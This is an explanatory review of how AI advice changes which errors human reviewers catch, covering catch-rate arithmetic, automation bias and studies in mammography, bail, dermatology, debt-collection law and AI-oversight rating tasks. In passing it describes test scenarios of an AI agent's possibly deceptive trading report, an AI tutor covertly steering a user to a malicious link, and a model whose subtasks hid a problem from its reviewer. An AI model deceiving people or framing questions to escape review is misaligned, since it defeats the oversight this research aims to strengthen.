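# How AI advice changes which errors human decision-makers still catch

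## What are hybrid decisions, and what kinds of error do they leave?

In a hybrid decision, an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives a recommendation and a person makes the final choice. In breast screening, for example, software examines a mammogram and either marks a patch of tissue as suspicious or marks nothing. A radiologist then looks at the same image and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. Judges setting bail, bank staff approving loans and managers sorting job applications can work in a similar way. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual argument for leaving the final choice to a person, which is that the person can override the AI when its recommendation is wrong.

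Hybrid decisions can work well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The share of cancers that screening detected rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Screening with AI support still missed about one cancer in five, and these totals do not show why. The software may have failed to mark some cancers that a radiologist working alone would have seen, and radiologists may have dismissed others that the software had marked. A hospital that wanted to prevent more of these errors would need to know which kind it was dealing with, because too much faith in the software and too little require nearly opposite remedies.

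Better AI advice usually means fewer errors in the final decisions, but the errors that remain may differ in kind from those made before. Finding out whether they do takes a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

### The four outcomes

The AI's recommendation can be right or wrong, and so can the final decision.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | The person keeps a correct answer | Harmful override |
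| **AI wrong** | The person catches the AI's error | The AI's error gets through |

The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors for which the person's final decision is right. A *harmful override* is a case in which the AI was right and the final decision is wrong. The *remaining errors* are the errors in the final decisions after the person has reviewed the advice. They include harmful overrides and AI errors the person did not correct. *Error composition* is the breakdown of the remaining errors by origin, kind (such as a missed cancer or a false alarm), severity and the group of people affected.

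Research groups use different terms for these outcomes. Schoeffer and colleagues call a catch "correct overriding" and a harmful override "wrong overriding". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure these outcomes, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. The German verb *verschlimmbessern* means to make something worse by trying to improve it, and In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* applies it to people who override an AI that is more accurate than they are.

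A rate also depends on its denominator, and published figures are easy to misread for this reason. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of X-rays from children with brittle bones, counts 86 occasions when most of the radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right on 76 of these, or 88%. That is a good record, but it is not a catch rate, because the 86 occasions leave out every AI error that most of the radiologists accepted.

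Experiments that ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's need similar care. This design lets researchers see when people change their minds, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start are excluded, because they can't show whether the person relied on the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on topics from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When people's first answer was correct and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. The share of all AI errors that people catch will generally be lower, because it also counts cases where both the person and the AI were wrong at first.

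In the same data, people made more errors in these tasks by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Correct advice contradicted their first answer in 21% of all cases, and they adopted it only 34% of the time, so roughly 14 in every 100 decisions ended as harmful overrides, in which people rejected correct advice. Wrong advice contradicted their first answer in 13% of cases, and people gave up a right answer for a wrong one in fewer than 3 of every 100 decisions.

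### The arithmetic of remaining errors

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the catch rate, and *h* the rate of harmful overrides among the cases the AI gets right. Then:

remaining error = (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *a*·*h*

The AI is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of cases, and the person fails to correct a share 1 − *c* of those. The AI is right in a share *a*, and the person wrongly overrides it in a share *h* of those. The final error rate is the sum of the two, (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *ah*. This formula only adds up errors and doesn't depend on any theory of how people think. It is the complement of an identity that Schoeffer and colleagues use, in which final accuracy equals the correct advice people keep plus the wrong advice they correct.

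In an invented example, a clinic replaces an AI that is right in 80% of cases with one that is right in 95%. Its staff now see far fewer mistakes, so they check the advice less closely and interfere with it less.

| Per 1,000 cases | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy (*a*) | 80% | 95% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 40% | 20% |
| Harmful override rate (*h*) | 5% | 1% |
| Errors the AI makes | 200 | 50 |
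| AI errors that staff catch | 80 | 10 |
| AI errors that get through | 120 | 40 |
| Correct answers that staff spoil | 40 | about 10 |
| Remaining errors | 160 | about 50 |
| AI's share of remaining errors | 75% | about 81% |

Patients are much better off with the newer AI, since errors fall by about two thirds, but staff review no longer reduces the number of errors overall. With the older AI, the staff prevented a net 40 errors per 1,000 cases. With the newer one, they catch 10 errors but change about 10 correct answers to wrong ones, so the clinic would do as well by following the AI every time. A larger share of the remaining errors also now starts with the AI. Even though there are fewer errors in total, this matters if the AI's errors affect different patients than the staff's own or differ in how serious they are.

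The formula also gives the break-even point for review. Catches outnumber harmful overrides only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a*·*h*, or equivalently, if *c*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The catch rate must therefore be more than 4 times the harmful override rate for an AI that is right 80% of the time, more than 19 times at 95%, and more than 99 times at 99%. A reviewer who changes one correct answer in 200 to a wrong one would have to catch about half of the 99% system's errors to break even.

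A reviewer cannot outperform the AI just by overriding it more often. Someone who becomes more sceptical of all its advice will catch more errors but also spoil more correct answers. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a reviewer who cannot tell correct advice from wrong can never be expected to beat an AI that is right more than half the time. If the AI is right in 70% of cases and the reviewer accepts a random 70% of its recommendations, only 58% of the final decisions will be right. Reviewers do better with discernment, which raises *c* without also raising *h*. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little separately from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

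### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Suppose an AI gives advice on ten cases and is right on seven. One reviewer accepts all of its advice. Another overrides six recommendations, correcting the AI's three errors but replacing three correct answers with wrong ones. Both reviewers get seven cases right, but the first reviewer's errors all came from the AI, while the second reviewer introduced all three of their own. A warning to be more sceptical of the AI might help the first reviewer and would probably hurt the second.

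*Automation*, Skitka's report to the US space agency NASA, describes an early experiment with a similar result. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that their instruments were always right. Over 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, against 83.68 for students without it. On six of those events, the aid stayed silent when a response was necessary, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Comparing only the overall scores would show the improvement but miss these errors.

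The pattern seen with old cockpit software also appears with recent language models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that assistance from these models changed people's overall accuracy by only a few points, while their accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell steeply.

### Automation bias and the unaided catch rate

Skitka and her collaborators used the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The idea came from aviation research, as computers were taking over more of the work in the cockpit. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied simulated flights in airline-style cockpits and, in *Automation bias*, divided the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. A pilot makes an omission error by not acting because the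 system raised no alert, and a commission error by following a wrong instruction from it. A radiologist can make both kinds, by overlooking a tumour that the software did not mark or by ordering tests for a shadow that it did mark.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a mistake made with a machine's help is automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to the person. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction may be showing automation bias if an instrument contradicts it, but not if there is no contrary sign available. The paper also separates a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which people see it and follow the machine anyway.

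Jovchevski and colleagues recount one of the founding experiments, a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots who received this advice, 75% followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. Some pilots would have made the mistake without any automation, so misplaced trust in it does not account for the whole 75%.

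A low catch rate may mean that people defer too readily to the AI, or that the AI's errors fall on hard cases that people would have got wrong by themselves. To tell which, we need the *unaided catch rate*, which is the share of the cases the AI got wrong that people get right without seeing any AI advice. If the catch rate is well below the unaided catch rate, the advice has led people to get cases wrong that they would have got right without it. If the two rates are equal, the advice has done no visible harm, even if both are low. A person's general accuracy can't replace the unaided catch rate, because people often struggle with the same cases as the AI (researchers call this overlap error correlation).

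*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for dangerous bulges in the brain's arteries, shows both situations. Each reader saw the scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings (63%) when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 (23%) with the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. That rate is modest, but it gives no sign of deference. The inexperienced readers did just as well alone, so their drop with the AI is a sign of deference. With only 30 readings per group, the contrast is more useful as an illustration than as an estimate of how much experience helps.

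In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with sham AI results under three different sets of conditions. Twelve of the AI results were deliberately wrong, including four that called cancers normal. The radiologists nearly always caught these four cancers when they worked alone, missing 2.7%, but they missed between 20.7% and 33.0% when they saw the AI's advice.

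For the eight healthy patients whom the sham AI called abnormal, radiologists asked for an unnecessary follow-up scan in 80.5% to 86.0% of readings, so they caught the AI's error in fewer than 20% of readings. Without AI, the same radiologists had asked for an unnecessary scan in 51.4% of readings. The advice raised the error rate considerably, but the unaided rate was already well over half as high, so the catch rate alone would overstate the advice's effect. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the final analysis covered only five radiologists and the unaided session always came first.

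### What a study has to compare

A study of hybrid decisions needs results for people alone, for the AI alone, and for people with the AI. The people-alone results are needed to calculate the unaided catch rate, and the AI-alone results to tell whether human review improved on the advice or made it worse.

In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers than the ones they gave. A study that compared only the two groups of physicians would have missed this and reported that the AI made little difference. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4 and may produce a different result, but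 Sánchez, whose search ran to August 2026, found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis.

The gap also appears outside medicine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined earlier experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. There were 106 of these experiments, according to MIT Sloan, their business school. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People could still have done better with AI than without it, if the AI alone did better still.

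Researchers also need to know the right answers, which are often hard to get outside the laboratory. Bernstein and colleagues could use cancers confirmed by biopsy, but bail decisions have no equally firm standard. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released without it. The decision determines which outcomes can be observed, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

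*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a risk-scoring formula's recommendations changed a judge's error rate, without knowing the error rate itself. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received the recommendations in a random selection of cases and decided the others without them. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain the same proportion of people who would offend if released. That proportion is unknown, but subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels it out. The trial allowed only upper and lower limits on how the formula alone compared with the judge.

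The recommendations left the judge's error rate essentially unchanged. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended. The judge's catch rate could not be calculated even with this design, because that requires counting all the formula's mistakes, and some of those involved people from whom the judge required cash bail.

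## Do people catch fewer AI mistakes once they have seen its advice?

In most experiments that make the comparison, people get fewer of the cases the AI gets wrong right when they have seen its advice than when they work alone. This can happen even when the advice makes them more accurate overall. The size of the drop varies widely, and in a few settings it is small or absent.

### Accuracy on the questions a model got wrong

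In July and August 2026, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters. The 3,957 questions resemble the work of overseeing AI systems. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI agent's report was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

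Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument for it. The candidates appeared in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence, so raters could not just pick the one it ranked highest.

Another group worked through subtasks from a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, which split the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. If its answers to a subtask mostly agreed, Gemini filled in the result for the rater to accept or edit; otherwise, it left the subtask to the rater. It then either broke the unresolved parts down further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

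Neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much. Raters answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on their own, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its candidate answers. On the questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with its subtasks. On the questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks, which roughly offset the losses.

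The mix of errors people made also changed, according to the published figures. Sonnet was wrong on 347 of every 1,000 questions.

| Per 1,000 questions | Raters alone | Raters with Sonnet's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong, raters right | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet wrong, raters wrong | 220 | 276 |
| Sonnet right, raters wrong | 155 | 107 |
| Raters' errors in total | 375 | 383 |
| Share of raters' errors that Sonnet also made | 59% | 72% |

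Raters made about as many errors as before, but more of those errors were on questions that Sonnet also got wrong. People employed to find Sonnet's mistakes would therefore find only 71 per 1,000 questions, instead of 127. With Gemini's subtasks, total errors fell slightly, from 375 to 355 per 1,000, but the share that Gemini also made rose from about 62% to about 81%.

Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the raters with help may have differed from those without it. But a weaker group of raters would probably have done worse on every kind of question, and the assisted groups did worse only where the model was wrong. Voting does not explain the pattern either, because individual raters were also less accurate on questions the model got wrong. Averaged across the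 eight sets of questions, their accuracy was 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with subtasks. The study cannot show which kind of help lowers accuracy more, because the candidate answers all came from Sonnet and the subtasks all came from Gemini.

"Model wrong" refers to the answer each model gave in a separate run, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web in that run but not when they were assisting raters. In one of these sets, raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower than raters working alone. Some of them were probably following bad suggestions on questions that Sonnet got right when it could search. The table counts such errors as the raters' own, so it may understate how many came from the AI's advice.

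### How raters came to accept wrong answers

One of the deception questions concerned an AI agent that bought shares after an insider's tips. Its report to its manager mentioned the tips but denied acting on them directly. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, because it disclosed the part the tips had played. All three unaided raters agreed. The raters with help saw one argument that the agent was hiding the real basis for the trade and another that it had partly disclosed it. All three called the report deceptive, but with less confidence than the unaided raters had in their answer. They seem to have had doubts but followed the advice anyway.

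Raters seldom chose the right answer even when it was on the screen. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right. Among raters who picked one of the candidates, only 11% chose the right one on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about users' preferences. These questions are hard, and unaided raters got only about 28% and 36% right on the ones Sonnet got wrong in the held-out portion of each set, but the raters who saw candidate answers did worse. They did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so its argument for that answer was probably more persuasive.

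The subtasks misled people in a different way. In one conversation, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. The user preferred a reply that took up this specific worry over one that opened with generic sympathy, and three unaided raters made the same choice. Gemini's subtasks asked which reply showed more empathy and which was better overall, and Gemini had already filled in the generic reply for both. All three raters with subtasks chose the generic reply. They took between 57 and 347 seconds, against 27 to 80 seconds for the unaided raters, so haste doesn't explain the result. They had gone through a series of steps that looked like careful analysis, but each step repeated Gemini's own preference. (The user's preference is not a firm standard of correctness, because raters could not see the earlier conversation.)

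On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. Raters mostly checked answers the model had already given, although the method was meant to involve people where the model's confidence was low.

Advice can also cause errors on questions the model gets right. On one question, raters had to identify a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three raters with advice saw only its subtasks. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters found the right one.

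### Questions on which the model was unsure

Several of the same researchers had earlier tested people on questions on which a model had little confidence, where human judgement ought to be most useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each. Of the 122 questions in the final comparison, the model got 46 right and 76 wrong.

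On the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong, participants were right 19.3% of the time alone and 24.6% with the suggestions. The increase could easily be chance, but plausible effects range from a drop of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 13, which rules out a fall as large as the one Shi and colleagues found. On the questions the model got right, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%.

Even here, the share of participants' errors that fell on questions GPT-5-mini also got wrong rose from about 70% when they worked alone to about 76% when they saw its suggestions. The suggestions had mostly removed errors on questions the model got right, so errors on the questions it got wrong made up more of the remainder. A rise in this share therefore does not by itself show that people have become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

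The catch rate may have held up for several reasons. The unaided rate was already low, so it had less room to fall. The model's second suggestion could be right when its main answer was wrong. The "unaided" participants could also use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so some may have seen AI advice too.

Participants still adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time when its answer was wrong. They were right in 22.0% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected the suggestions. Xu and colleagues also examined questions on which both suggestions were wrong. On 18 of them, most participants who saw the suggestions still found the right answer. On 15 others, most participants without them were right, but most who saw them were wrong. Some of these 15 questions involved tedious work, such as evaluating a long nested logical expression.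 A careful person can do this alone, but checking a suggested answer requires the same work, and participants seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut.

Xu and colleagues also tried subtasks, which failed completely on the 17 questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, the tutor's supposed subject, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The model combined the subtask answers itself, so participants had no control over the final answer and these were not quite hybrid decisions. But they show how an AI can hide a problem from a reviewer by choosing which questions to ask. In the later study, Shi and colleagues had the model state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it.

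### Doctors who gained accuracy and caught fewer errors

Specialists might be harder to mislead than online raters, who are rarely experts in the questions they answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

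The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Another 105 answers were wrong both before and after. Of the 128 final errors, 23 (18%) were new.

This count of new errors does not show how many of the AI's mistakes the physicians caught, but Chanda and colleagues report enough detail to work that out.

| Of 736 decisions | Before seeing the advice | After seeing the advice |
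|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, physician right | 48 | 31 |
| AI wrong, physician wrong | 44 | 61 |
| AI right, physician wrong | 171 | 67 |
| Physicians' errors in total | 215 | 128 |
| Share of errors made where the AI was also wrong | 20% | 48% |

The AI was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians got 48 of these right before seeing its answer (52%) and 31 afterwards (34%). They made 40% fewer errors in total with the advice, so this study gives no reason to withhold it. But the errors they shared with the AI rose from 44 to 61, or from a fifth of their errors to almost half.

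The table also shows that wrong advice caused at most 17 of the 23 new errors. In those 17, a physician gave up a right answer after the AI suggested a wrong one. In the other six, the physician changed a right answer that the AI had agreed with. In another 61 decisions, physicians kept a wrong answer after the AI suggested the right one.

The cited passages appear to have strongly influenced physicians. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no passage seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Apparent support was also useful, because physicians adopted correct advice in 77% of decisions when a passage seemed to back it and in 34% when none did. A passage can cover the right disease and drug without showing that the AI's answer is correct, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

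It is hard to tell how much of this the passages caused. Physicians rated them after seeing the AI's answer, so those the answer had already persuaded may have been more inclined to find support for it. The numbers are also small. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the changes in both directions may have come from reconsidering alone.

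### Deliberately wrong advice

Some researchers insert errors into the AI's advice themselves so that the errors don't fall mainly on hard cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and put errors into three of the six for the other.

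Physicians offered the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The averages include physicians who never looked at the advice, so its effect on those who did was probably larger.

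In a reply to the trial, Zwaan and colleagues objected that any wrong information would have had the same effect. A colleague's mistaken opinion might mislead a physician just as easily, in which case the result would not show a particular susceptibility to AI advice. The trial cannot settle this because it had no group that received the same wrong diagnoses from another source. The AI's error reaches patients either way, so the distinction matters more for prevention, where training people to distrust AI would not address a general tendency to accept what they are told.

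The trial also had no group without advice, so it does not show whether the flawed recommendations made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. Another experiment, which tested 223 healthcare professionals on simulated diagnoses, did include that comparison. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without it.

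An older, much-cited study of mammograms found larger differences but has the same gap. According to Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that they were using a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions. The radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

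More experienced radiologists caught more of the wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group caught fewer than half. These figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how often radiologists would have read the same cases correctly without a suggestion. The conditions were also unusual, because suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, right after a run of correct ones. The study is good evidence that radiologists can defer heavily to what they believe is AI, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often they do so with a real AI product.

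### Time pressure and payment

People in experiments may have too little reason to check. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this with reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it answered correctly. Their accuracy was about 25 points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender".

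In a second experiment, participants worked under time pressure, and in a third, they received payment for each correct answer and feedback on how they had done. Both changes affected how well people did overall, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy, so effort and motivation cannot fully explain the drop. Because the third experiment combined payment with feedback, it cannot separate the effect of wanting to be right from that of learning that the chatbot makes mistakes. Puzzles designed to mislead may also exaggerate the problem, because a confident wrong answer from a chatbot reinforces the one people were already tempted to give.

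### Reviewers who caught most of the AI's mistakes

Human review has done better in some settings. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI assistant on debt-collection cases from Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, but the company suing must still meet certain legal requirements, such as giving the date of the last payment and providing evidence for it.

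The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and linked to the lines in the court file it relied on. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. On six of the seven requirements, they were also more accurate than the assistant alone.

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but students without the assistant tended to be right slightly more often on the same cases. This difference is in the same direction as in Shi and colleagues' study but much smaller. Random assignment makes the comparison more trustworthy, but it rests on only about 100 wrong recommendations out of more than 1,400.

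The assistant also changed which errors students made. Without it, they often rejected valid paperwork. For minor requirements, where the company could fix a defect by amending its complaint, students accepted 69% of valid cases without the assistant and 82% with it. They also caught more cases in which a company had asked for more money than its original complaint allowed, 61% without the assistant and 94% with it. This second improvement is uncertain because there were only 18 such cases.

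The students worked under better conditions than court staff do. They had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds that the study covered, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. Reviewers who catch so few defects on their own can't catch many fewer with AI advice. The same assistant might help overworked reviewers catch more defects even if it made careful reviewers catch fewer.

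*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined everyday decisions by workers at a child-welfare hotline, who choose which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. An older statistical tool gave them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This shows that they could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent, but not that they judged the wrongly scored reports as well as they would have with no score.

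### What makes a mistake easier to catch

Independent information probably helped in both settings. The hotline workers knew what the caller had said, which the fault in the scores did not affect. The law students had the complete court file. Someone who sees only the AI's conclusion has much less information to check it against.

People can still accept wrong AI advice when they have the information needed to reject it. In Shi and colleagues' deception questions, raters could read the whole conversation they were judging. On the insider-trading question, unaided raters judged the report correctly, but raters with AI help read the same report and accepted the wrong answer.

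The effort needed to use the evidence may matter more. People are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The law students improved most on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages, such as finding the date of the last payment. Once the assistant pointed to the right line, they could check it in seconds. In Xu and colleagues' study, checking an answer to a nested logical expression took as long as solving it from the beginning.

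It also matters whether the evidence can settle the question. The law students and the dermatologists both received citations. The law students could use theirs to test the AI's claim, because the cited line shows whether a complaint states the date of the last payment. A textbook passage about a skin disease can be accurate and relevant but still leave several answers possible, so citing it could make a wrong answer look well supported to the dermatologists.

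This explanation comes from comparing studies that also differ in their participants, their tasks and the number of possible answers. The number of possible answers has a large effect on the catch rate. The law students only had to decide whether each requirement was satisfied, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong recommendation was right. But a dermatologist who rejected a wrong answer still had to choose the right one from the rest. Chanda and colleagues suggest a more direct test, pairing both right and wrong advice with evidence that supports it, contradicts it or merely concerns the same topic.

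## Does a more accurate AI make people less likely to catch its mistakes?

A more accurate AI probably does make people less likely to catch its mistakes, but the evidence is thinner than the idea's popularity suggests. Discussions often conflate three claims: that people catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes as it becomes more accurate, that they make more errors in total with a better AI than with a worse one, and that they are slow to notice when a good AI deteriorates. The claim that people are slow to notice deterioration has the best experimental support, although the main experiment is small. A falling catch rate follows from a simple argument about effort, but hardly anyone has measured it directly. The evidence that total errors rise is weak.

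To test any of these claims, a study has to vary the AI's accuracy or what people believe about that accuracy. Comparing people who see advice with people who don't cannot test them, because everyone who sees the advice gets it from an equally accurate AI.

### Why a reviewer might check less

The idea that people are less likely to catch a more accurate system's mistakes comes from aviation. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an experiment in which volunteers worked on simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers caught far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied over time, an effect the researchers called complacency. When watching the gauges was their only task, they were good at catching the failures in either case.

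The study compared steady reliability with changing reliability. Its result suggested that busy people stop watching a system that behaves predictably, and researchers still build on that explanation. But it does not show that people catch a smaller share of a system's mistakes when the system is more reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies decades of this work to AI agents and warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the weaker oversight.

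Economists reach a similar conclusion without assuming any lapse of attention. Checking a recommendation takes effort but helps only if the recommendation is wrong. If an AI errs in one case out of five, a reviewer has to check five cases, on average, to find a mistake. If it errs in one case out of a hundred, the reviewer has to check a hundred, and each check takes as much effort as before. A reviewer who weighs the expected benefit of a check against the effort will therefore check less thoroughly as errors become rarer.

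In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) express this argument in formulas. Let *p* be the AI's error rate and *e* the reviewer's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. The catch rate, *q*(*e*), rises with effort. In the model, reviewers never replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one, so the final error rate is *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)) and more effort can only lower it.

Suppose the reviewer earns *R* for every correct final answer. More effort raises expected pay at a rate of *R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q*′(*e*) is how quickly the catch rate rises with effort. The reviewer keeps adding effort until this gain no longer covers the added cost. Yin and colleagues give a simple example in which the catch rate equals the effort and the cost of effort is *e*²/2. The reviewer's best choice is then *e* = *Rp*, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum,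 halving the AI's error rate halves the catch rate.

With *R* set at 4, the formula gives these results:

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4% |
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 1% | 4% | about 1% |

A lower catch rate can come with either more or fewer total errors. When the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the reviewer catches a smaller share of its mistakes, and the final decisions contain more errors. A further drop to 1% removes most of those errors, even though the reviewer now catches almost none of the AI's mistakes.

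In this example, a more accurate AI increases total errors only while the reviewer is catching more than half of its mistakes. Below that rate, the loss from weaker checking is too small to outweigh the AI's improvement. The online raters in Shi and colleagues' study and the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study caught well under half of the AI's mistakes. If they behaved as the formula predicts, a more accurate AI would reduce their total errors.

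### What it costs to keep people checking

An employer could try to keep reviewers alert by paying them more. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, modeled what this would cost in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). In their model, as Yin and colleagues describe it, the employer cannot see how hard a reviewer works and can only reward accurate results. When AI errors are rare, a reviewer can collect nearly all of the reward by accepting everything. The pay needed to make checking worthwhile is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so if the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the employer must pay about ten times as much for the same vigilance.

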